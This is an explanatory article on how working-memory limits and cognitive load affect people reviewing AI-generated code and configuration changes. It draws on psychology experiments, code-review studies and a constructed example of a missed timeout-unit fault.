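# Cognitive load and working-memory limits in human review of AI-generated code and configurations

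## What does a reviewer have to keep in mind?

In code review, someone other than the author reads and checks source code, usually before it becomes part of a working product. For most of the history of software, people wrote code at roughly the speed a colleague could read it. AI systems now write code and configuration files much faster than that, and people still check them. A reviewer has to relate parts of the code to each other and to things that are not on the screen, using a working memory that holds only a few items at once. Psychology and software engineering can both help determine how far that limit explains the errors reviewers miss, and what tools can do about it.

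### The change and the verdict

Companies once inspected code in a formal procedure that Michael Fagan described in 1976. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli describe a move in industry towards a lighter practice, in which the reviewer looks only at what is new. The unit of review is then the change, a set of edits submitted together.

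Reviewers usually see a change as a diff, a display of the differences between two versions of a text. The tool puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right, marks the lines that differ, and leaves out most of the unchanged text. For an experiment with 50 software developers, Baum and colleagues built a review tool modeled on commonly used products. It showed at most four unchanged lines above and below each block of edits, and reviewers could click to see more. A pull request is a request to add a change to a project, and it contains the diff, a description and a comment thread.

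The reviewer reads all this and reaches a verdict: approve the change, ask for corrections, or comment without deciding. Approval usually clears the way for someone to merge the change, which makes it part of the shared code. Teams want several things from the exercise, among them code that is easier to maintain and colleagues who know what the others are doing. The aim that matters most here is the detection of faults, meaning errors that a reviewer should catch. (Many studies call them defects.)

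A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes whole changes with little step-by-step direction, so a person may first see the work as a finished pull request. A configuration file is a text file that holds a program's settings, such as a database address or how many seconds to wait for a reply. With infrastructure as code, a tool also uses text files to create servers, networks and permissions automatically. Agents edit all these files as readily as program code, and reviewers see both kinds of edit in the same sort of diff.

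### Seven, four, or something in between

Working memory is the small, short-lived store in which a person holds and combines information while doing a task. A reader uses it to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. A task's cognitive load is the demand it places on working memory. One influential theory divides this load into three kinds.

The best-known estimate of the store's size comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People who hear a list once can repeat about seven items from it. Miller's more lasting contribution was to show that the limit is mainly on the number of items, not the information in each. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people who can repeat seven decimal digits should manage only two or three random English words, because a word carries many more bits than a digit. In the experiment Miller reports, they managed about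 five words and about nine binary digits. He called each item a chunk, meaning several things that a person's knowledge lets them hold as one.

People can therefore hold more by building bigger chunks. Someone learning Morse code first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, then whole words. Miller also describes Sidney Smith, who practiced renaming groups of binary digits (101 becomes 5, for example) until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. Volunteers who had studied the same trick for five or ten minutes gained much less. Miller's explanation was that the renaming has to be almost automatic, or the person loses the next group while still working on the last one.

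Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven across different experiments was a coincidence. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments in which people could neither rehearse the material nor group it into larger units, and arrived at an average of about four chunks. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), he gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were prevented from silently rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

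Researchers still disagree about how much working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list several studies with estimates between five and seven. They also compared the tests used by the two main camps and found that the results differed by about one unit. They concluded that the tests measure the same capacity, but that in one of them the operation the person is carrying out takes up a unit that the usual count leaves out. This matters for review because a reviewer has to hold in mind what they are checking for as well as the code. "About four chunks" is a reasonable working figure, but it is not a measured constant for people reading diffs.

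Programs add a difficulty because a reader has to remember each variable's name together with its value. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, showed 15 people ten such pairs for two seconds each, then asked for the values. People recalled about seven on average, which the researchers attribute partly to the absence of a distracting task. In a second experiment, people worked through a program one line at a time, doing a small sum on each line with no way to look back. They reached about the eighth line before making a mistake. Of 101 mistakes, 53 were numbers that a person would get by confusing two of the variables, and these tended to come late, when there was more to remember. The samples were small and the programs artificial, but the pattern agrees with laboratory work on word lists. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits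 Memory for Bindings*, found that with longer lists people mixed up the words on the list but very rarely offered a word that had not been on it. On this account, people forget which items belong together before they forget the items themselves.

### What counts as one item depends on the reader

How much code fits into a chunk depends on what the reader already knows. The classic evidence comes from chess. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* recounts Simon and Chase's view that experts have no more memory capacity than novices, but recall more of a position because each of their chunks contains more pieces. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the experts lost most of their advantage.

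McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, applied the idea to code. They gave 53 people five chances to study a 31-line program and write down what they remembered. Half saw the program as written, and half saw its lines in random order. More skilled programmers recalled clearly more of the real program, but not reliably more of the scrambled one. By the last attempt, every expert who had seen the real program reproduced the line that opens a standard loop for reading in a table of numbers, and no beginner did. The study had only six experts, three for each version, so the size of the gap means little. A pooled analysis of many fields by Sala and Gobet (2016), *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, did find that experts keep some advantage even on shuffled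 material, probably because a few small familiar patterns survive the shuffling by chance.

The length of a diff is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. A loop that a senior developer recognizes as one familiar pattern may be six separate items to a newcomer, or to the same developer reading an unfamiliar language.

People also differ in working-memory capacity, which psychologists measure with a complex span test that makes a person store one thing while working on another. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a common version. The participant solves a small sum such as (1 × 2) + 1, judges whether a number shown next is the right answer, and then sees a letter for 0.8 seconds. After three to seven rounds, the participant picks out the letters, in order, from a grid of twelve. The sums keep the participant from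 repeating the letters under their breath. Scores run from 0 to 75 in the data described in *Human performance across decision making, selective attention, and working memory tasks*. A score ranks people against each other but does not give the number of chunks someone can hold. In Baum and colleagues' study, 45 of the 50 reviewers took a shortened form of the test so that the researchers could compare span scores with the faults each person found.

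### Counting faults

Researchers judge a review by its effectiveness, which is the share of existing faults the reviewer finds, and its efficiency, which is the number of faults found per hour. If a change contains ten faults, a reviewer who finds four in half an hour has an effectiveness of 40% and an efficiency of eight faults per hour. A colleague who finds seven in two hours is more effective, at 70%, but less efficient, at 3.5 faults per hour. A tool that speeds up review can therefore raise efficiency while lowering effectiveness.

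Measuring effectiveness, the share of faults that reviewers find, requires knowing how many faults there were, and in everyday projects nobody knows. Baum and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of open-source projects could model the number of faults found, but not the share. Experimenters get around this by planting faults. Baum's team took three real changes to a text editor and added errors until the small change contained three faults and the two large ones nine and ten. This gives a known total, but it relies on the experimenters' idea of a realistic fault.

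Faults also differ in how much of the code a reader needs to find them. A localized fault is visible in one place, while a delocalized fault can be found only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of separate parts of the code. The smallest of Baum's changes, which lets users rearrange the columns of a file browser, has both kinds. It includes a method that takes a column's old and new positions, in that order. Some of the limits that the method checks are off by one, which a careful reader can spot without looking anywhere else. Elsewhere in the diff, a call to the method passes the two positions in the wrong order. The call looks correct until one compares it with the method's definition. Two of the researchers sorted the faults independently and compared their lists, and the team counted 6 of the 22 as delocalized. The phrase "much more easily" in the definition leaves room for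 judgement, and the boundary is probably less sharp than the count suggests.

### A constructed example: the timeout

In a hypothetical case, two of a company's programs share a setting, `request_timeout`, which determines how long they wait for a remote server before giving up. Its value is 30, in seconds. Both programs multiply it by 1000 before passing it to a function that expects milliseconds. A developer asks a coding agent to change the setting to milliseconds. The agent edits the configuration file and one of the two programs, then opens a pull request.

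| File | Before | After | In the diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `settings.yaml` | `request_timeout: 30` | `request_timeout: 30000` | Yes |
| `checkout.py` | `connect(timeout_ms=request_timeout * 1000)` | `connect(timeout_ms=request_timeout)` | Yes |
| `reports.py` | `connect(timeout_ms=request_timeout * 1000)` | the same | No |

Each edit looks correct alone, and a reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree. One changes the value from 30 seconds to 30,000 milliseconds, and the other removes a multiplication in `checkout.py` that the new unit makes unnecessary. But `reports.py` still multiplies the value by 1000, so it now waits 30 million milliseconds, or eight hours and twenty minutes, and nobody will notice until a server stops answering.

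To see the fault, a reviewer has to bring together five facts:

1. The setting used to be in seconds.
2. It is now in milliseconds.
3. `reports.py` reads the same setting.
4. `reports.py` multiplies the value by 1000.
5. The function that `reports.py` calls expects milliseconds.

Five facts is slightly more than Cowan's average and comfortably within Miller's, so the count alone doesn't settle whether a reviewer can hold them all. The count also depends on what the reviewer knows. An experienced reviewer may combine the first two facts into one ("the unit changed") and the last two into another ("this program converts from seconds"), which leaves three. A newcomer may need to hold all five separately and remember which file each belongs to. If memory for code fails in the way that Crichton and Oberauer found, the reviewer is likely to remember that a program stopped multiplying but misremember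 which one.

A reviewer can look at the first two facts again on the screen instead of remembering them, but looking again also takes effort. In another of Crichton's experiments, the whole program was available, but each expression stayed blurred until the participant pointed at it. People who started from the final line and looked up values as they needed them went back to each line 1.37 more times, on average, than people who read from the top. A reviewer does much the same kind of lookup when checking a program against a setting in another file.

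The other three facts are not in the diff. The reviewer must already know that `reports.py` uses the setting, or think to search the code for the setting's name. In this respect the timeout is harder than the delocalized faults in Baum's experiment, where reviewers could see everything they needed in the change. A reviewer who wrote `reports.py` last year might well notice the problem at the first line, even with an average span score, while one with an excellent score who has never heard of the program would probably approve the pull request.

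## What does cognitive load theory say, and does it fit review?

Psychologists developed cognitive load theory to improve teaching, and software researchers borrowed it later. Its founder, John Sweller, had given undergraduates number puzzles that they could solve only by alternating between two permitted moves. He recalls in *Story of a Research Program* that almost everyone solved the puzzles but very few noticed the alternation, so most students got the answers without learning the rule.

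*Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) explains how people can work hard at a problem and solve it without becoming more expert. People who meet an unfamiliar problem usually compare their current state with the goal, look for a move that closes some of the gap, and repeat. Psychologists call this means-ends analysis. It occupies working memory with the current state, the goal, the difference between them and the possible moves, which leaves little room to notice a pattern and store it. Stored patterns, or schemas, are the main difference between experts and novices.

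*Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) illustrates one remedy with a car that accelerates steadily from rest to 2 kilometers per minute in one minute. Students calculate whatever quantities they can, rather than just the distance traveled, as in a conventional exercise. Without a stated goal, they don't have to keep checking their progress against it, so they have more capacity for learning how the quantities relate.

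### Elements and the three loads

An element, in cognitive load theory, is in effect a chunk. Having to relate many elements to each other at once strains working memory, and Sweller calls the extent of this "element interactivity". Because the number of elements depends on what the reader knows, Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore that knowledge "largely useless".

In 1998 the same three researchers divided load into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the interacting parts of the task and depends on what the person already knows, so it changes only if the task changes or the person learns more. Extraneous load comes from the presentation of the material and the procedure the reader has to follow. They defined germane load as the effort that goes into building lasting understanding. They held that the three add up, and that learning suffers when the total exceeds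 the person's capacity.

Counting germane load toward total load made some findings hard to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lesson imposes 5 units of intrinsic load and 3 of extraneous load, and that a better layout removes the 3. If the student puts the freed capacity into germane effort, the total is still 8. Yet many studies measured a lower total after such improvements. The 2019 paper therefore defines total load as intrinsic plus extraneous load, and uses "germane" for the working-memory resources a person spends on the intrinsic part. Under this definition, the total in the example falls from 8 to 5, and the student has 3 more units available for the material itself.

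The 2019 paper also drops the assumption that a person's working-memory capacity is constant. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, students had less capacity after unbroken practice than after practice with gaps.

### Sorting the timeout example

In the timeout example, a coding agent changed a shared setting from seconds to milliseconds but updated only one of the two programs that use it. The reviewer's work divides roughly as follows.

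| What the reviewer does | Kind of load | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Relates the old unit, the new unit and each program's conversion | Intrinsic | Knowing the system better, or a simpler change |
| Remembers the new value in `settings.yaml` while finding the matching edit in `checkout.py` | Extraneous | Showing the two edits together |
| Searches the code for other programs that read the setting | Mostly extraneous | Listing every use beside the edit |
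| Works out why both programs convert the value, and remembers that they share it | Germane effort, spent on the intrinsic part | Skipping it, and knowing less next time |

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. If the setting were named `request_timeout_ms`, its unit would be visible wherever it was used, and a reader of `reports.py` would see at once that multiplying by 1000 was wrong. The person choosing the name might consider this a matter of presentation, but for a reviewer the name is part of the code under review. In a lesson, the teacher settles such questions by deciding what students should learn, but nobody makes that decision for a reviewer.

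A bigger difficulty for the theory is that `reports.py` is missing from the diff, and a file the reviewer never thinks of puts no load on working memory. Showing the file would raise the load but also make it possible to see the fault. Cognitive load is the mental effort of combining facts a person already has, so the theory cannot by itself explain a miss caused by lacking one of them.

### Presentation effects on a screen full of code

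Most of the theory's practical advice is about extraneous load. This advice comes from experiments that compare two versions of a lesson, and researchers have named the effects they found.

The split-attention effect occurs when a reader needs two separate sources and has to combine them mentally. In a geometry lesson, for example, neither the diagram nor the written solution makes sense alone. Tarmizi and Sweller reported in 1988 that learning suffers when the two are apart, and the remedy is to write each step on the part of the diagram it refers to. The same problem arises when the sources are separated in time, as when narration lags behind an animation. Diffs constantly split attention, because a tool that lists changes by file separates a call from the method it calls whenever the two are in different files.

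Presenting information side by side can also do harm. Chandler and Sweller (1991) gave people a diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs, with or without text describing the same thing. The diagram alone worked better, a result known as the redundancy effect, because readers of both had to spend effort finding out that the text added nothing. By the same reasoning, a pull request description that restates each edit in English wastes the reviewer's working memory, while one that explains why the timeout now uses milliseconds adds something the diff lacks. However, a reviewer can't assume that the description and the code are both correct, as a student can with a lesson's text and diagram, so a mismatch between them is a useful clue.

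Signaling means marking the parts that deserve attention, for example with color, arrows or headings. Mayer and Moreno, who study multimedia lessons, list it among the ways to reduce load. Diff tools already do this by coloring the lines that changed. In the timeout example, the color draws the reviewer's attention away from the fault because nobody edited the faulty line.

Segmenting means breaking material into parts. Spanjers and colleagues found that novices learned more efficiently from an animation with pauses than from a continuous one, while people who already knew the subject gained nothing from the pauses. This result applies only loosely to review, because an animation disappears as it plays and a diff does not. An experiment by Pollock and colleagues is a closer parallel because it used material too complex to take in at once. Learners who first saw the elements separately, and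 then saw everything with its connections, did better than learners who saw everything twice. Reviewing a large change file by file might help for the same reason, provided that someone then looks at the files together, since reviewing them only separately will miss faults in how they fit together.

All these effects depend on what the reader already knows. In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps novices is less useful to people who know more, and can eventually hinder them. Worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out, teach beginners well, but more advanced students learn more from solving problems themselves. The extra guidance is redundant for experts, but reading it still takes effort. A note saying that `connect` expects milliseconds would help a newcomer but slow down the person who wrote `reports.py`. A senior developer is also a novice in any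 part of the system they have never opened, so tool designers can't solve this with one setting for juniors and another for seniors.

The theory can also inform how many people should review a change. Kirschner and colleagues found that groups learned more efficiently than individuals from high-load tasks, but less efficiently from low-load ones, because group members had to spend effort communicating. If that holds for review, a second reviewer who discusses the change with the first helps more on a tangled change than on a simple one.

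### Learning and detecting

Helgesson and Runeson, in *Towards Grounded Theory Perspectives of Cognitive Load in Software Engineering*, point out that Sweller's theory developed around learning rather than solving tasks in general. They searched two large databases for papers from 2015 to 2020 that applied the theory to software work. Of 87 matches, they kept 11 as relevant, and only one of those used the theory to study software engineering broadly. Sweller and colleagues place performance at work under mental workload models, a neighboring family of theories that shares several principles with cognitive load theory.

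In these experiments, a student normally receives all the information the problem requires, and the experimenter later tests what the student retained. A reviewer receives only part of the information, decides when to stop looking, and succeeds by noticing a fault during the review, even if they forget it later. A reviewer can also learn a great deal about the system from a change and still miss its fault.

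The limit on combining things does apply to review. While a reviewer holds the new unit in mind and reads a second file, anything else the display makes them hold competes for the same working memory. Presentation effects tend to disappear or reverse when the material has few interacting elements, so a testable prediction is that a clearer layout will help reviewers find delocalized faults but make little difference to localized ones.

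Lower load does not always improve performance. Helgesson and Runeson quote Paas, Renkl and Sweller as saying that performance falls when load is either very low or very high. When experimenters based review checklists on cognitive load theory, higher load was associated with better performance (see the section on presenting changes).

For a reviewer, germane effort matters most after the review. Someone who has to diagnose a failure in `reports.py` next month will need to know which programs share settings and where each one converts units. Working that out today delays the verdict and may reveal no additional fault. A tool that listed every use of the setting would save the reviewer a search, and they might use the saved effort to ask why both programs convert the value. But they might just as easily approve the change sooner and learn less about the system than they would have by searching.

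### Do developers learn less when AI writes the code?

Two experiments from 2026 found that people learned less when they worked with AI-generated code than when they wrote the code themselves. A simple reading of cognitive load theory suggests that they should learn more. Sweller and Cooper showed in 1985 that algebra students learned better from studying worked examples than from solving equivalent problems, and a function written by an AI system looks much like a worked example.

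Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had developers use an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives details of the study in *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They built two features and then took a quiz they knew was coming. Those who coded by hand averaged 67% and those with the assistant 50%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

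Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Participants who handed it the coding or debugging averaged below 40%. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. Each group had two to seven people, and participants chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

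*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits files directly. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used the agent. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would be asked about their own code afterwards. Those who used the agent produced more accurate pages in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

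Students who reviewed the agent's edits still scored lower on average than those who used the chatbot. The seven who accepted edits file by file at least some of the time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, against 62% for the six who sometimes accepted edits by simply sending the next prompt, but the seven had also done better on a web programming test beforehand. On the questions closest to a reviewer's work, which asked how the page would behave if a given piece of code changed, Balepur and colleagues found no marked difference between agent and chatbot users. They suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood what the page did without knowing the code behind it.

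When the students then had to extend their pages without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. The students who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

These results are compatible with Sweller's theory, because worked examples teach only people who study them. In 1987, Van Merriënboer and Krammer saw this problem in introductory programming courses and proposed giving students unfinished programs to complete, since students can't finish a program without reading the part that is already there. A user can accept an agent's finished code without reading it. Some students in the web page experiment said they felt no need to review the edits because they could see the page working. Anthropic suggests that getting "painfully stuck" probably helps people master a skill, and that the participants without AI may have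 become better at debugging by resolving more errors of their own. This fits the theory less well, because Sweller's early work treats much of that struggle as effort that gets in the way of learning.

Other evidence from the same year is weaker but supports a similar conclusion. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often learned new programming languages. They reported almost no change in finding and fixing bugs. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people modifying an unfamiliar codebase, suggests that AI let those with a moderate understanding of the system complete changes that others failed to complete without it. Understanding the codebase remained hard, however.

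Participants in both experiments were building something, and they were tested within hours at most. A reviewer who opens an agent's pull request has usually done even less of the work than the person who prompted the agent. The reviewer probably learns less too, but neither experiment tested this.

### Circular explanations and loads that do not add up

The best-known critique is by de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*. One of his objections is that explanations based on load can be circular. If students do better with a new layout, a researcher can credit lower extraneous load or greater germane effort, and can reverse the explanation if they do worse. Unless researchers measure load separately, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

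Sweller and colleagues concede part of this. Many of the experiments behind the original effects did not measure load, and researchers took better test results as support for the theory. The history of germane load is also a good example of the critics' point. Practice on varied problems raised load and improved learning, which seemed to contradict the earlier effects. Researchers then distinguished productive, or germane, load from unproductive load.

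But the theory has also made predictions that could have failed. Paas and van Merriënboer expected varied practice to help students who studied worked examples, because they had capacity to spare, and to hurt students who solved conventional problems, because they had none to spare. They found this pattern in their 1994 experiment. Chen and colleagues likewise found that worked examples helped with mathematics problems that had many interacting parts, while students learning simple definitions did better when they had to produce the answers themselves.

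De Jong also objected to adding the loads together. Intrinsic load is the complexity of a task and germane load is something a learner does, so their sum has no clear meaning. The 2019 revision removes the worst of this problem by taking germane load out of the total. Helgesson and Runeson accept the objection but reply that it makes little practical difference, since every kind of load draws on the same limited capacity. Their reply is enough to justify cutting wasted effort, but not to calculate whether a particular diff will exceed a particular reviewer's capacity.

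The charge of circularity applies to review as well. No one can say in advance how many separate items the timeout will count as for a given reviewer. If that reviewer misses the fault and we explain the miss by saying there were too many items, the miss is our only evidence of overload unless load was also measured.

### How researchers measure load

The simplest way to measure cognitive load is to ask people how much mental effort they invested, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, a method Paas introduced in 1992. Sweller and colleagues consider the scale sensitive, and as valid as physiological measures, but small changes in procedure affect the ratings. A single rating at the end is higher than the average of ratings given after each task, so a study that asks reviewers once per session is not comparable with one that asks after every change.

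The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks for six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A slow review tool could raise the frustration score without adding to working-memory load. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Productivity* that people use rating scales differently, that the scores have no objective baseline, and that filling in a form can interrupt the work. In review, the ratings also leave out anything the reviewer doesn't know to consider, so someone who has never heard of `reports.py` will truthfully report that the timeout change was easy.

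An overall rating also cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load, a distinction tool designers need. Leppink and colleagues developed a ten-item questionnaire to separate them, and Sweller and colleagues call the early results promising. The questionnaire relies on people knowing whether the difficulty came from the material or from its presentation, and a reviewer struggling with a long diff may not be able to tell.

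Secondary tasks measure cognitive load without asking people to rate it. In one version, people tap a steady rhythm with a foot while they work, and an uneven rhythm suggests that the main task is using more of their capacity. The tapping itself adds load, which may disturb the performance that the researcher wants to observe. It also does not distinguish between kinds of load.

Eye and brain measures can be taken while the reviewer reads. Pupils widen as load rises, although van Gerven and colleagues found this in young adults but not in older ones, and pupils also respond to light. Eye trackers record how long a person looks at each line, but a long look can mean either confusion or interest. Antonenko and Niederhauser found that electrical activity recorded from the scalp differed with the expected load when people read linked web-style documents. Gonçales and colleagues surveyed software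 engineering research and found 33 studies that measured developers' load. Signals from the body also reflect movement, emotion and room conditions, which experimenters can control in a laboratory but hardly at all in an office.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues studied cognitive load in an office setting. For four days, 21 developers at the software company SAP noted each task, whether they used generative AI, and how much load they felt on a seven-point scale. A wristband recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. The ratings varied with the type of task and the use of AI, and the wristband data explained little beyond that. The researchers recommend wearable sensors only as a supplement to other evidence. Because they judged the sensors by how well the readings matched the developers' own ratings, the study cannot show which was closer to the real load. Felt and measured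 load can differ, as they did in an experiment on AI assistance described in a later section.

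## Does limited working memory make reviewers miss faults?

Limited working memory probably makes reviewers miss some faults, but the best evidence is a modest correlation in a single experiment, and it held only for faults that require combining separate parts of the code. Because load is hard to measure during a review, Baum and colleagues' experiment compared people with different working-memory capacities, using the three changes described earlier. If reviewers miss faults because they can't hold enough in mind, those with larger working memories should miss fewer.

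### Fifty reviewers and a memory test

Each developer first reviewed the small change, which showed 31 lines of new code in two files. The two large changes, which showed 233 and 490 lines in seven files each, followed in random order. Reviewers took as long as they liked and looked only for errors that would make the program behave incorrectly. The span test came last and gave one point for each letter recalled correctly, up to 50.

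Of the 50 people who finished all three reviews, 46 were professionals, and none had contributed to the text editor whose code they reviewed. Most took part online. The rest worked for one company and did the reviews one at a time in a quiet room.

The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of reviewers, to compare span scores with the number of faults found. Tau is 1 if the reviewer with the higher span always found more faults, −1 if that reviewer always found fewer, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. For delocalized faults, tau was 0.24. If there were no ties, this would mean the higher-span reviewer found more in 62% of pairs and fewer in 38%. For localized faults it was −0.01, and for all faults together it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from chance.

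A correlation of 0.24 among 45 people is not very robust. It met the team's threshold for statistical significance, but excluding the person with the lowest span score would weaken it, and excluding another person, who rushed through the reviews, would strengthen it. The researchers kept both. Based on the plotted scores, they suggest that a high span may be necessary for finding many delocalized faults but is not sufficient, since many people with high span scores found few.

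### Ten points of span, or forty minutes

The team also fitted an equation that predicts how many of the six delocalized faults a person finds:

faults found = −3.69 + 0.0865 × span score + 0.0215 × minutes + 0.27 × review practice + 0.85 × company setting

"Minutes" covers all three reviews. "Review practice" is a scale of how often the person reviews code. The last term applies only to people tested at the company.

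If two online reviewers have the same amount of practice and each spend an hour, the equation predicts that one with a span score of 45 will find 10 × 0.0865, or about 0.87, more delocalized faults than one with a score of 35. To make up the difference with time alone, the lower-scoring reviewer would need 0.865 ÷ 0.0215, or about 40, more minutes, which is a lot compared with the 59 minutes the average reviewer spent on all three changes. The equation predicts about as many extra faults found for being in the company group as for the ten extra points.

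The equation accounts for roughly half of the variation between reviewers. That figure is probably too high, because a computer procedure chose the four factors from a longer list by how well they fitted these same 45 people. When the team used the procedure to predict all faults, it dropped span and kept only time, with about one extra fault for every 15 minutes.

### Why span may not be the cause

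To show that greater working-memory capacity improves reviews, an experimenter would have to change people's capacity and see whether their reviews changed. Baum and colleagues rule this out on ethical grounds, so they could only measure people's existing capacity and check for other differences that might explain the result.

Reviewers with higher memory spans tended to have more experience with Java, the language of the code, and to report feeling fresher before they began. Neither was closely related to finding delocalized faults, so neither obviously explains the link between memory span and finding them. But working-memory capacity is also a component of general intelligence, and people who reason well may do better on both the span test and the review. An earlier study by Bergersen and Gustafsson found that working memory influences programming performance through programming knowledge.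 A larger working memory may therefore help mainly by making it easier to learn to program over many years, in which case performance in a review would depend directly on the reviewer's knowledge.

The height of a reviewer's screen correlated with finding delocalized faults almost as strongly as working-memory span did, at 0.22. A taller screen might help by showing more of the change at once. But the company's developers tended to have taller screens and found more faults in general, so the data can't show whether screen height itself helped.

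Two problems narrow the range of ability in the sample. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 42 did not complete the other two, and those who dropped out had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. At least half of those who took the span test scored 45 or more out of 50, so it could hardly distinguish between the people at the top. The researchers expect that a more typical group would show a stronger effect, which is plausible but has not been shown.

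### Larger changes, smaller shares

The size of the change made a much clearer difference than a reviewer's working-memory span. Reviewers found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

| Review | Faults found, on average | Delocalized faults found, on average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 1.76 of 3 | 0.76 of 1 | 8.5 |
| First large change | 3.68 of 9 or 10 | 0.66 of 2 or 3 | 30.0 |
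| Second large change | 2.98 of 9 or 10 | 0.68 of 2 or 3 | 20.7 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted, so they also compared one kind of fault across sizes. The small change contained one call with swapped arguments, and one of the large changes contained two. Reviewers caught the swap in the small change 76% of the time. Among the 25 who saw that large change before any other large one, 36% caught one of its swaps and 32% caught the other. Nobody in this group who had missed the swap in the small change caught either of the later ones. About half of those who had caught it missed the next swap, even though they had just seen one.

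The averages also suggest that detection drops more for delocalized faults than for localized ones as changes get larger. In the small change, reviewers found the delocalized fault 76% of the time and the localized ones 50% of the time. In the large changes, they found about 27% of the delocalized faults and 38% of the localized ones. The comparison is loose because the faults were different, but it fits the idea that scattered facts get harder to combine as the code around them grows.

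The advice to keep changes small may not hold for very small ones. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each touched several files and checked whether developers later had to change the same files to fix a bug. These fixes were least common after pull requests of around ten files and more common after both very small and very large ones. They suggest that a very small pull request may not give reviewers enough context to judge it.

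The two studies measure different things. Baum and colleagues knew how many faults each change contained and could calculate the share that reviewers found. Whether a change later needs a bug fix depends on that share too, but also on how many faults the author made and how often the file has bugs anyway. Even a carefully reviewed two-line edit may well need fixing again if it is in the project's most fragile file. The field data are therefore consistent with the experiment, but they show that a team can't expect fewer bugs simply because its pull requests are tiny.

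### Too much to hold, or less effort?

Reviewers may miss more faults in a large change because it overloads their working memory, or because they try less hard. If overload were the main cause, larger changes should reduce fault detection most among reviewers with low working-memory capacity. Baum and colleagues looked for this effect and found nothing close to statistical significance, though their sample was too small to rule it out.

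The reviewers read faster in the larger changes, averaging about four lines a minute in the small change and about nine and 21 in the two large ones. Some of the code in the longest change had only been moved, which would explain some of the speed but probably not all of it.

Effort also seems to explain the results of the second large review better than working memory does. People spent about a third less time on it than on the first and found about a fifth fewer faults, so they found slightly more per hour. The entire drop was in localized faults, and the average number of delocalized faults found hardly changed. The company's developers, whom the researchers judged to be more motivated, reduced their time less.

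This is also a reason not to treat the 40 minutes in the equation as a recommended review time. Slower reviewers found more delocalized faults than faster ones, but when the same people sped up, they found as many as before. Practice on the first large change may have made up for the lost time. Or the slower reviewers may have been more conscientious, and writing up each fault also takes time.

Jahncke's (2023) master's thesis, *The Influence of Code Complexity on Review Efficiency, Effectiveness and Workload*, provides limited evidence that overload makes reviewers miss faults. Developers at a German software company reviewed code with varying numbers of branches and levels of nesting. With more complex code, they reported a higher workload, took longer and found fewer faults. The longer review times suggest that giving up alone doesn't explain the missed faults, although the thesis relies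 on the developers' own ratings of workload. In the checklist experiment mentioned earlier, by contrast, higher reported load went with better reviews.

The two explanations may be hard to separate in practice. A reviewer who finds it tiring to keep seven files in mind may start to skim, and limited working memory would then be the cause of the drop in effort.

A file's position in a review can matter too, and researchers have suggested working memory as a reason. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a fault, and half the reviewers saw those two files swapped. One fault was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although a comment just above it promised them 10% off. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers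 would find it in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference to the other fault, a missing instruction that let the program run on into the wrong case.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers may use up their working memory on the early files, or that their attention may fade. Fading attention looks more likely, because the comment and the faulty rule were only a few lines apart, and working-memory span made no difference to finding such localized faults in Baum's experiment.

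### Putting related code together

Baum and colleagues tried to reduce what reviewers had to keep in working memory by rearranging the large changes. Their theory was that a tool should show related pieces next to each other, such as a method and the code that calls it, so that the reviewer can compare them before forgetting the first. Each reviewer saw the two large changes in different arrangements, one better than the other according to the theory. If memory is the problem, the better arrangement should help, and people with low spans should benefit most.

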